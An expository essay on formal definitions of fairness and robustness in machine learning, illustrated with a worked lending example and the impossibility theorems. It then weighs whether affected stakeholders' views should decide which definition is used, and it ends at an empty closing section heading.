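# Using stakeholders' views to choose formal definitions of fairness and robustness for machine learning systems

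## Formal definitions of fairness and robustness, and why they conflict

Machine learning models are programs that learn patterns from past records and use them to make predictions about new cases. Banks use them to predict who will repay a loan, and courts to predict who will reoffend. People commonly want these models to be fair, so that they do not put anyone at an unjustified disadvantage, and robust, so that small or irrelevant changes in the input do not disrupt the output. Neither word is precise enough to test, so an engineer or auditor who wants to check a model needs a formal definition, a mathematical condition that the model meets, fails, or meets to a measured degree.

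Researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness, but many are mathematically incompatible, so a model that satisfies one will usually violate another. Someone therefore has to choose among them, and one proposal is to let stakeholders, the people who are affected by a system or responsible for it, guide that choice.

### Specifying a property of a model

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) borrows a notation from formal verification, the part of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. M ⊨ P means that a system M satisfies a property P. For example, M might be a program whose parts run at the same time and share a file, and P the property that the parts never get stuck waiting for each other. A proof covers every possible run of the program, so nobody has to test the runs one by one.

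For a machine-learned model, Wing adds a third term and writes D, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M satisfies property P given data D. D includes the data developers use to train and test the model and the unseen data it will process in use. The extra term matters because a model works only for certain kinds of data. A hiring model can't reasonably be expected to be fair for every conceivable population of applicants, so whoever specifies the property must also say which populations it should hold for. Wing leaves open how to do this and notes that it could be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model.

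Verification also works only for properties that can be stated formally. Some desirable properties may have no adequate formula, and for those the published version of *Trustworthy AI* suggests that legal, policy and social norms could supply a context in which someone can pose a formal question. If P captures fairness badly, a model can be unfair despite a valid proof that D, M ⊨ P.

### The fairness definitions, on one lending example

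Take a lender with two groups of applicants. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay. Group B has 100, of whom 30 would. In both groups the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. That gives these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 27 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 3 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 14 |
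| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 56 |

G is an applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is the share of approvals among applicants in group A who would repay. Four common definitions of fairness each require a share of this kind to be equal in the two groups.

| Definition | What must be equal for G = A and G = B | Group A | Group B |
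|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given G) | 62% | 41% |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G) | 90% | 90% |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G) and P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, G) | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, G) | 87% | 66% |

So the same model is fair by two of the definitions and unfair by the other two. An applicant from group B has a complaint if they compare the groups' approval rates, but not if they would repay and compare their chances with those of a similar applicant from group A.

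In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, demographic parity forbids perfect prediction whenever repayment rates differ. A lender would violate it by approving exactly the people who would repay, 60 in one group and 30 in the other. The second objection assumes that the repayment record is a sound measure of who deserves a loan, which some defenders of demographic parity dispute.

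Hardt and colleagues call definitions of this type "oblivious", because anyone can check them from the counts alone, without knowing which features the model uses or why the groups differ. Checking the other three definitions requires more information.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar predictions. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) write this as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y. Mx is the set of probabilities with which the model gives x each possible outcome, D measures how far apart two such sets are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If d puts two applicants at a distance of 0.05, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. The moral judgments are all made in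 choosing d, which the formula does not define. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to provide it, and want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their framework.

Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, is the requirement that a person's prediction stay the same if their protected feature had been different. A protected feature is a characteristic, such as gender or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. For an applicant in group B with features x, the condition is

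P(Ŷ(G←B) = y | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ(G←A) = y | X = x, G = B)

for every possible prediction y. The arrow means "set the group to this value in a causal model", a set of equations for how each characteristic of a person influences the others. The calculation has three steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background factors from what is known about them, then changes the group, then recomputes everything that the group influences, including the prediction. In a lending case that Kusner and colleagues discuss, prejudiced employers make group membership affect employment, and employment affects default. Changing the group can then change the employment record as well.

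User studies often use a simpler version of counterfactual fairness that changes only the protected feature in a copy of the application and compares the two decisions. A model that doesn't use the protected feature passes this test automatically, but it may fail the full one. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so a price based on car colour alone overcharges them even though it ignores race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) object in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that the definition depends on a prior decision about which imagined worlds to compare with the actual one and how to judge their closeness to it. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness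 Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition ends up close to demographic parity, a much simpler condition.

Procedural fairness concerns how a model makes decisions. Its simplest form limits the inputs: Ŷ = f(X_S), where X_S contains only features from a permitted list S. The best-known case leaves out the protected feature, but this is a weak safeguard. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Classification* that many features with a slight link to gender, such as the websites in a browsing history, together predict gender well, so a model can still infer gender when it is not an input.

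### Why the group definitions conflict

In the lending example equalized odds holds while approval rates and repayment shares differ. A better engineer could not have avoided this, and a short identity shows why. Four quantities describe the model's behaviour in one group:

- p, the base rate: the share of applicants who would repay.
- TPR, the true positive rate: the share approved among those who would repay.
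- FPR, the false positive rate: the share approved among those who would not.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share who would repay among those approved.

In a group of N applicants the model correctly approves N × p × TPR people and wrongly approves N × (1 − p) × FPR. Among approved applicants, the ratio of non-repayers to repayers is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR].

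Solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A, the right-hand side is (60/40) × (8/54) × 0.9 = 0.20. For group B, it is (30/70) × (14/27) × 0.9 = 0.20. Both match the 20% false positive rate in the example. Now suppose the lender wants approved applicants in B to repay as often as those in A, at 87%, while still approving 90% of repayers. The false positive rate in B must then be about 5.7%, or 4 people out of 70. Predictive parity and equal opportunity both hold, but applicants who would not repay get loans 20% of the time in group A and 6% of the time in group B, which violates equalized odds.

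Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity for criminal risk scores, where the "positive" prediction is the unwelcome one, that a defendant will reoffend. Chouldechova proved that if base rates differ and PPV is equal across groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. Barocas and colleagues state the condition that the classifier must make at least some false positive errors. For example, a lender who approves half the repayers in each group and nobody else has a PPV of 100% in both groups and equal error rates across them, but turns away 45 people who would have repaid.

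The proof explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both observations held in the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so error rates had to differ between the groups wherever the score satisfied predictive parity.

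*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding theorem for the many models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. It shows that three conditions can all hold only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group turn out positive. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who turn out negative.

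The proof fits the lending example. Calibration forces the scores in group A to add up to 60, the number of repayers, and those in group B to add up to 30. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of non-repayers, each the same in both groups by the balance conditions. Then

60y + 40x = 60 and 30y + 70x = 30.

Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first leaves 100x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a human loan officer as much as to a model.

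Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate t for repayers and the same rate f for non-repayers. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other will repay, demographic parity then requires 0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f, which gives t = f. The lender would have to approve repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, so its decisions would be no better than random selection at identifying who will repay.

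Some fairness definitions can be satisfied together. If the lender approves 30 people in each group, and 24 of those 30 repay in each, demographic parity and predictive parity both hold, but the lender has approved 40% of the repayers in A and 80% in B. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined seven common definitions for yes-or-no predictions. They found 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, that a model can satisfy but that cannot be extended with another definition from the list. They counted a combination as possible only if it leaves the model some real freedom over a range of base rates. This requirement is weak, since a combination can meet it and still force poor accuracy on one group.

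Accepting small violations does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantify the remaining conflict for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that a weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance between groups equals the model's mean squared error times a measure of how unevenly the groups split between outcomes. They call this product the total unfairness budget.

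The lending model can serve as a test. If every approved applicant gets the pooled repayment rate of approved applicants (81 out of 103) as a score, and every refused applicant gets the pooled rate of refused applicants (9 out of 97), the mean squared error is 0.127. Group A makes up 67% of repayers and 36% of non-repayers, a difference of 0.30, so miscalibration and imbalance must add up to about 0.039. Equalized odds holds exactly, so imbalance contributes nothing and miscalibration accounts for the full amount. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift this amount between miscalibration and imbalance, whereas a more accurate model reduces it. The terms carry signs, so an injustice in one direction can cancel one in the other when they are added.

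Real credit data show the same pattern. Barocas and colleagues compared lending rules on Federal Reserve data for 174,047 people, assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Under the rule that maximized profit with a separate cut-off for each group, the true positive rate for Asian applicants was twice that for black applicants. When approval rates were equalized instead, the false positive rate for black applicants was more than three times that for Asian applicants.

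One could instead try to remove the difference in base rates, for example by resampling the data until the rates match. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which the model then appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, while data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Kusner and colleagues question the outcome itself. They argue that if group B repays less often because employers discriminate against its members, a fair lender should not use raw repayment as its target, and the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity is no longer relevant. This is a serious point, but it replaces the dispute about formulas with one about causal models. It also does little for a lender who still wants the other definitions, because counterfactual fairness is incompatible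 with equalized odds and predictive parity, according to a 2023 theorem by Beigang that Defrance and De Bie cite.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness definitions, however long, can certify a model as fair. Whenever the data of two groups differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list fails some further test, even if base rates are equal. The theorem guarantees only that this further test exists, not that anyone would mind a model failing it, so someone still has to judge which tests belong on the list.

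### Robustness over a perturbation set

Robustness has a simpler formula than fairness but leaves even more unspecified. Let the perturbation set S(x) contain the changed versions of an input x that should not change the model's output. The model M is robust at x if M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in S(x). A looser definition requires only that the model's accuracy stay within some margin when its inputs change in the permitted ways.

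This definition of robustness can't be applied until someone specifies S(x), the set of inputs that must get the same output as x. If S(x) contains only x, every model is robust. If it contains every possible input, the only robust model is one that gives everybody the same answer. A lender would presumably want a decision to stay the same if the applicant's income is off by a rounding error, but not if the applicant loses their job.

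S(x) usually contains every input within a radius r of x, measured by a chosen distance d. The choice of distance affects which inputs count as close. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, list three common options. The L0 distance counts how many features changed, the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature. If an application's features share a common scale, changing one feature by 0.3 gives a smaller L0 distance than changing nine features by 0.1 each, the same L2 distance, and a larger L∞ distance.

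| Distance | One feature changed by 0.3 | Nine features changed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 9 |
| L2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two alterations are equally large under L2. The first is smaller under L0 because it changes fewer input values, while the second is smaller under L∞ because its largest change to any single value is smaller. A certificate of robustness "within 0.1" under L∞ covers the second alteration but not the first.

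Tocchetti and colleagues summarized 380 papers and concluded that robustness is "ill-defined" across the field. Some researchers use the term to mean stability when the model's parameters are slightly wrong. Others mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are imperceptible changes that an attacker designs to cause errors. Still others mean resistance to natural perturbations, such as the noise in a photograph taken in poor light. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not in another.

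A distance measure cannot determine which changes should matter, because that depends on the task. Wing illustrates this with two contradictory requirements for a model that recognizes cars. On the road, it should recognize a dented car just as it would an undamaged one, but in quality control on a factory line, it should react to the dent. Some researchers conclude that the perturbations must come from what stakeholders ask for, while others look to changes that still leave the input recognizable to people.

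Some formal definitions of fairness are closely related to robustness. The simple version of counterfactual fairness is robustness with a perturbation set that contains only the same application with the protected feature changed. Individual fairness limits how much the output may change when one person's input is replaced with another's. In each case, someone has to decide which differences between inputs should not affect the result.

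### The choices inside "choosing a definition"

Asking someone which definition of fairness or robustness they prefer combines several questions, because two people can agree on the formula and still disagree about other parts of the definition.

- Which groups or features. In US lending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. That still leaves open whether to test each characteristic alone or in combination, and a model can treat women and older people well on average while treating older women badly. For procedural fairness the question is which features the model may use, and for individual fairness it is which features make two people similar.

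- Which formula, and for which outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the answer to the purpose of the decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, treat the impossibility results as a reason to ask which definition suits a given setting, rather than to satisfy several of them partly. The outcome needs a definition too. In the Federal Reserve data a "bad" borrower was, among other things, anyone at least 90 days late on a single account.

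- Which tolerance, meaning the largest departure from the ideal value that someone accepts. It can be a difference or a ratio. The four-fifths rule from US employment law treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lending model's approval rates have a ratio of 41/62, or 66%, and fail. If the lender cut approvals to 6.2% and 4.1%, the ratio would stay the same while the gap fell from 21 percentage points to 2. Most studies measure the difference; *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses the ratio.

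- Which perturbations, under which distance and up to what size. This includes the changes that the model must ignore and, as the dented car shows, the changes that it must not ignore.

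## Should the views of affected people decide the definition?

Many researchers think that the people a system affects should choose among the conflicting definitions, or at least have a large part in the choice. In its plainest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several formal definitions conflict, and the mathematics that proves the conflict does not rank them.
2. Ranking them depends on values and on the setting in which the model will work.
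3. The people who bear the consequences have standing to take part in the choice, and they know things that bear on it.
4. Therefore their views should guide the choice.

People who accept all of this can still disagree sharply, because "guide" could mean almost anything from "inform" to "settle".

### Where the argument comes from

Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate definition in a given setting is the one that matches people's idea of fairness there. They place their work in descriptive ethics, the empirical study of what people believe about right and wrong. A survey showing that most citizens approve of a punishment is an example. An argument that the punishment is cruel would belong to normative ethics, which asks what people should do. They also point out that no simple and widely accepted moral principle would settle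 the choice of definition.

Their experiments, in which most participants' choices fitted demographic parity, therefore measure what people believe. Anyone who recommends demographic parity on this basis must also assume that developers ought to adopt the definition people believe in. That assumption is normative, so an experiment about beliefs can't test it.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, give more weight to who defines fairness. They object that researchers produce only definitions that fit into a short formula and skip the question of who gets to decide what is fair. They cite philosophers who hold that the best judges are the people a moral decision affects, together with experts who understand its context. Including experts matters because a probation officer or a loan adviser may qualify as one without bearing any of the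 consequences.

Jung and colleagues also don't want people to vote on formulas. They think people often cannot state their idea of fairness but can recognize unfairness in a particular case, so they ask whether two individuals must get the same outcome, or whether one must do at least as well as the other. They don't ask what outcome anyone deserves, so a model could satisfy every comparison and still treat everybody badly. To illustrate the difference between unfairness and injustice, they retell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that police at a campus protest had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else.

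Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) make the broadest claim. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, they argue that nobody can study robustness, security, interpretability or fairness without specifying what stakeholders request. Ordinary training needs only a model and data. To study robustness, researchers must also specify which changes the model should withstand. To study security, they must specify which attacks it should withstand, and to study interpretability, they must specify who should be able to understand the explanation. Methods that seem to need no such requests usually include one implicitly. For example, a method that prefers explanations with few features assumes that its users want short explanations.

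This is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whose requests count. A bank also makes a request when it tells its engineers to care only about profit. So Liu and colleagues support premise 2 but leave premise 3 open.

Wong (2020) gives the fullest defence of premise 3 in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that the choice of a definition is a political question because every option favours somebody. For example, judges using a risk score want to know how many of the people it flags will reoffend. Defendants, especially those from a minority, want their chance of being wrongly flagged to be no higher than other people's. Wong then appeals to the all-affected principle from democratic theory, under which people significantly affected by a decision ought to take part in it, directly or indirectly.

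### Four strengths of the claim

Affected people's views could guide the choice in at least four ways.

- As evidence. The decision-maker finds out what people think, weighs it along with everything else, and may decide against them.
- As a tie-breaker. Moral argument and law first remove the definitions that nobody could defend, and people's views select from the rest.
- As a veto. Nobody may use a definition that the affected people reject, though they need not choose the replacement.
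- As the final authority. Whatever definition the affected people choose is the one to use. This could be because their choice makes it fair, or because their choice is binding even when it is a mistake, as with an election.

Wong uses the most political language of the four but makes a moderate claim. Wong assumes that the competing interests are all morally justifiable, and says in a footnote that the argument needs only some options to be equally justifiable. People's views then serve as a tie-breaker between those options. Srivastava and colleagues come close to giving people's views final authority, because they write as if matching people's judgment were the whole standard, although they call their results a first step.

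Jung and colleagues also seem to support giving affected people final authority, since they regard fairness as subjective, but their algorithm does not fully grant it. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that respects the participants' comparisons. Two adjustable numbers set how far the model may violate those comparisons, so whoever sets the numbers has a good deal of the authority.

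### How much each premise supports

Premise 1 does not imply that incompatible definitions are equally good. Two incompatible accounts of a crime, for instance, need not be equally likely. Argument alone can eliminate some candidates. The example of the insurer that charges more for red cars shows that ignoring race is not a sufficient test. The impossibility theorems therefore do not establish that the definitions are tied, as they would have to be for affected people's views to serve as a tie-breaker. Using those views as evidence does not depend on premise 1, because a developer could learn something from affected people even if all the definitions were compatible.

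The theorems make it difficult to give affected people a veto. Suppose that defendants can veto any risk score with unequal error rates and that judges can veto any score that violates predictive parity. Reoffending rates differed between the groups in the COMPAS records, so defendants or judges could veto any score that makes ordinary mistakes. Allowing small departures from each criterion helps only a little. Some critics of such scores would welcome this result, but the vetoes would then decide whether courts should use a score at all, a question that Wong deliberately sets aside. Giving affected people final authority raises a related problem, because if they disagree, someone must combine their answers, and the choice of rule can determine which definition is adopted.

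Premise 2 is that the ranking depends on values, which is different from the claim that it depends on what people happen to value. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes two opponents who accept the first claim and reject the second. Holm holds that the legitimacy of an algorithm for medical referrals depends entirely on how accurate and fair its results are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept gaps between groups as long as the overall consequences for society are the best available. Neither position gives public opinion any authority, but both leave room for it as evidence, since a decision-maker who wants good consequences has to know how a wrongful refusal affects someone's life.

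Wong answers, following the philosopher John Rawls, that free societies contain many reasonable but incompatible moral outlooks, so no single theory of value can settle the matter for everyone. This is a good argument for using affected people's views to break ties but a poor one for giving them final authority, because it applies only to reasonable disagreement, and somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

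Premise 3 contains two claims, one about affected people's knowledge and one about their standing. The claim about knowledge is plausible, but only for some kinds of knowledge. A refused loan applicant knows how the refusal affected them but usually doesn't know how the lender's error rates compare across groups. The applicant's knowledge is enough to make their views evidence, but it doesn't give them authority over the definition, because by that reasoning an expert who knew more would have more authority.

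The claim about standing has more force. Wong mentions the view that imposing a serious risk on someone without their consent is wrong on the face of it. Taken alone, that view would give each person a veto. But Wong does not rely on it, and notes that philosophers dispute whether consent works this way when one decision affects many people. The all-affected principle gives people a say in the decision, but not a veto.

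The principle also covers more people than supporters of the argument tend to have in mind. If a court adjusts a risk score to equalize error rates and releases more people who go on to commit violent crimes, the victims are affected too.

Wielinga and Buijsman think standing has a better foundation. On their relational account, a developer should listen to affected people because that is part of treating them as equals, and this reason holds even if the resulting system is no better. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people take part in determining their actions and the conditions under which they act. They conclude that a group should have democratic control over an AI system that shapes its conduct.

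They also cite decades of research on legal and other procedures, which found that people are more satisfied with an outcome if they had a chance to be heard and the decision-maker seemed willing to consider their needs. If this is the reason for asking, it matters a lot who is asked. An anonymous survey of strangers gives a loan applicant no voice, even though it may produce excellent evidence about public opinion.

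Some philosophers reject the demand for participation altogether. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, the first being that the demand rests on weak grounds. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, though they allow that democratization may have drawbacks. This dispute mostly doesn't affect the weakest of the four claims, because a bank can find out what applicants think without giving them any control.

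### Can people be wrong about what is fair?

Majorities have approved of practices that later generations found appalling, so a definition can be unfair even if people consider it fair. Jung and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection, that biased participants will produce a biased model. They answer that the participants themselves will believe the model is unbiased, and that what counts as biased or fair is subjective in this setting. Anyone who wants a more neutral result should choose carefully whom to ask and how.

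Jung and colleagues call this subjectivity a well-established position in ethics and economics, citing Konow (2006), *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*. But Konow's answer is largely no, and the paper sets out to show that unbiased views of fairness exist and that researchers can measure them. Jung and colleagues also compare their method to moral perception, a theory on which people perceive moral facts. That comparison only makes sense if such facts exist.

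Konow's position is also a problem for premise 3. Konow wants to ask impartial spectators, who know the relevant facts and have nothing at stake, rather than implicated stakeholders, who stand to gain or lose. He takes the idea of the spectator from Adam Smith. The economist Milton Friedman was describing stakeholders when he wrote that a fair price means a high one to the seller and a low one to the buyer.

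To test the idea, Konow wrote eight scenarios about topics such as wages, welfare and pollution. In one, respondents chose how far a pulp mill should cut its discharge into a river, given the effects on the environment and on jobs. The mill was in a different part of the country so that respondents would not worry about their own work or water. One group read a short version, and another read the same text with an added passage about the consequences for workers and neighbours. Across the study, the extra information shifted the average answer, reduced the spread and influenced answers more than respondents' personal characteristics did. Konow takes this convergence as a sign that well-informed people without a stake approach a common view.

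The answers may instead have converged because of how Konow defined relevant information. Information counted as relevant only if it moved the average answer, and a passage that pushes all its readers in one direction may also bring their answers closer together, whether or not that direction is right. The experiment gives some support to the idea of an impartial view, but it does not show that anyone has reached one.

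Even so, the distinction raises a difficulty, because defendants and loan applicants have the best claim to be heard and also the strongest motive to prefer whichever definition suits them. In Wong's example, judges and defendants each favour the measure that serves their interests. Srivastava and colleagues list their participants' lack of a personal stake in the choice as a limitation. Konow would consider that an advantage. For him the weakness would be how little the participants knew, and some of them did ask for more context.

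A more modest reply to the objection seems better than subjectivism. Researchers and regulators hold moral beliefs too, and Wong observes that the public rarely has a say in the beliefs that researchers build into their measures. If fallibility disqualified affected people, it would disqualify everybody. On this reply, nobody has final authority, including experts, but affected people's views can still serve as evidence or as a tie-breaker.

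### Majorities and minorities

Suppose 90 of 100 applicants prefer a definition because it gets their loans approved a day sooner, but it doubles the other 10 applicants' risk of a wrongful refusal. A majority vote would choose that definition. The textbook chapter *Whose?* gives a similar case about an AI assistant for academic reviewers. If the assistant's designers settle disagreements by simple majority, every reviewer has equal weight, but the largest subfield benefits and interdisciplinary work suffers.

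Wong's reply draws on accountability for reasonableness, a procedure Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed to decide which treatments a health system should pay for when it cannot pay for all of them. Its four conditions require decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, allow challenges and revision, and submit to public regulation that enforces the other three.

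Critics complained that Daniels and Sabin never explained who counts as fair-minded. Wong therefore favours replacing that condition with one from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. In the example of the 100 applicants, the lender starts with the 10 and checks whether another definition would leave anyone with an equally serious complaint. The 90 would face a day's delay, which is less serious, so the lender sides with the 10. It cannot override their complaint by citing overall efficiency.

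This answers the objection, but it requires someone to compare a day's delay with a wrongful refusal, and counting preferences doesn't do that. To protect minorities this way, those who want affected people's views to have final authority would have to give up much of their claim. Those who want to use the views only as evidence could accept it without changing their position. A survey that reported the 10 applicants' answers separately would provide what Badano's condition requires.

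### People who have adapted to injustice

People who have always been treated poorly may stop expecting better and tell an interviewer that their treatment is fair. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Wielinga and Buijsman report one possible mechanism from Meyerson and Mackenzie's work on legal procedure: when authorities appear not to care what people think about their own treatment, those people's self-respect suffers. Someone who thinks little of their own claims is unlikely to assert them in a questionnaire.

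Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't solve this. *Whose?* compares a senior professor who writes 800-word reviews with a postdoctoral researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes 400 words at midnight. A system that treats length as a sign of care or expertise will learn to serve the professor. Similarly, a lender might see few appeals from one neighbourhood and conclude that people there are content, when they have no time to appeal or no hope of winning.

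One reply is that adaptation is a reason to ask better, by giving people fuller information, comparisons with how others fare, and time to discuss them. That helps, though nobody can be sure when it has helped enough. A more useful point may be that adaptation distorts answers mostly towards acceptance. A disadvantaged group's acceptance of a definition is therefore weak evidence in its favour, while an objection made despite low expectations deserves more weight, at least when it isn't simply self-interest of the kind that worries Konow. This is a reason to take a veto more seriously than an endorsement, and it counts against any method that treats the two as equally informative.

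### What rights and law already settle

Some choices are not open to consultation. For example, a lender could not start refusing applicants because of their religion, no matter how many respondents approved. One could go further and argue that legislators have already decided what counts as discrimination, so a developer needs to consult a lawyer rather than survey stakeholders.

Wong gives two reasons why the law is not enough. Algorithms find patterns that nobody had noticed, so they can disadvantage groups that don't correspond to any protected feature. Legislation also changes slowly, so a definition taken from existing statutes will lag behind. The dispute over COMPAS provides a further reason. ProPublica and Northpointe both opposed racial bias but disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased, and a general ban on discrimination by race leaves much of that disagreement unresolved.

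Rights rule out giving affected people's views final authority over the definition, unless defenders of that authority are willing to let affected people vote away one another's protections. Rights fit well with using those views as a tie-breaker, because rights first remove the options that no one should be choosing between.

### Consultation as cover

The remaining objection concerns how organizations use the argument once they accept it. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation washing" and give examples from other fields. Some cities require public workshops before they issue building permits, but the experts who run them can ignore residents' recommendations. In international development, agencies treated participation as a way to overcome local resistance to projects.

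Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes how organizations produce the same effect when they ask for a community's opinion after framing the problem, choosing the technical approach and fixing the options. By this standard, many studies of fairness definitions consult people late. Participants who must say which of two risk scores is more discriminatory cannot answer that the court should use neither. Jung and colleagues do not limit participants to a fixed list of formulas, but their participants cannot reject the model itself either.

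Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues of an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer. Letting them try out changes and discuss alternatives did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman read this as support for the value of being heard, but acknowledge that participants may just have realized that the original division was already the best one. A cynical manager could instead conclude that consultation raises approval without changing the plan. If so, approval after a consultation is poor evidence that the consultation was genuine.

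Sloane and colleagues still want developers to consult affected people, but to treat participation as work, with consent and pay, to design each consultation for its setting, and to maintain long-term partnerships where the aim is justice. Wong's conditions on publicity and appeals would help too, since outsiders could compare the reasons a developer gives with what people said. A developer could also announce beforehand which answers would lead to which definition, so that anyone could check whether the answers could have changed the choice.

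Software companies make money by selling one product in many places, and Sloane and colleagues point out that the participation is rarely repeated in each new place because every round costs money. The residents of one city may choose a definition with great care, and people in the next city then have to live under it without having had a say. The first city's views are still some evidence about what would suit the second, but they should have no force as a veto or final authority there, because they are not the views of the people affected.

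### Does the argument carry over to robustness?

Liu and colleagues think the views of affected people should decide the definition, and part of their case is persuasive. They describe a model that must separate triangles from circles and could learn either of two rules, both of which work perfectly on the training data. Which rule is useful depends on where people will use the model, and the developer cannot learn that from the training data. Wing makes the same point with the example of the dented car.

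Another of their examples gives less support to letting stakeholders decide. A developer trains a model to distinguish sea turtles from tortoises in photographs. Most of the sea turtles appear against blue water, so the model learns to recognize the water. A marine biologist would tell the developer to look at the feet or the shell. That advice isn't just a preference. Even if every stakeholder voted to rely on the background, the model would still fail on a sea turtle on a beach.

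So once someone has fixed the purpose, whether a change to the input alters the correct answer is often a matter of fact. Premise 2 then holds only in part, and the two halves of premise 3 may apply to different people. Passengers bear the consequences if a driverless car misreads a muddy road sign, but a road engineer knows far better how muddy signs get. Where the facts settle the question, no tie-breaker is needed, and people's views can only be evidence about those facts, often not the best available.

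Premise 1 also looks different for robustness. Fairness definitions conflict because base rates are unequal, while two perturbation sets can often be combined by requiring the model to withstand both. This works until the combined set contains changes that ought to alter the output, as with the dented car. Even before that point, a larger set is harder to withstand, and someone may have to give up accuracy or money to achieve the added robustness.

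Defining robustness also requires value judgements, such as how much accuracy on clear days a carmaker should sacrifice for fewer errors in fog, or whether it is worse for a scanner to miss a tumour in a blurred image or to send a healthy patient for surgery. Knowledge of biology and optics isn't enough to answer these questions, and the people who would suffer the errors have as good a claim to be heard on them as loan applicants have on fairness. Fairness also depends on facts, such as whether red cars have more accidents or whether a repayment record reflects an employer's prejudice. A developer who wants to use stakeholders' views for either property has to separate the parts of the definition that stakeholders can settle from the parts that someone needs to measure.

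## Choosing whom to ask and describing the decision to them

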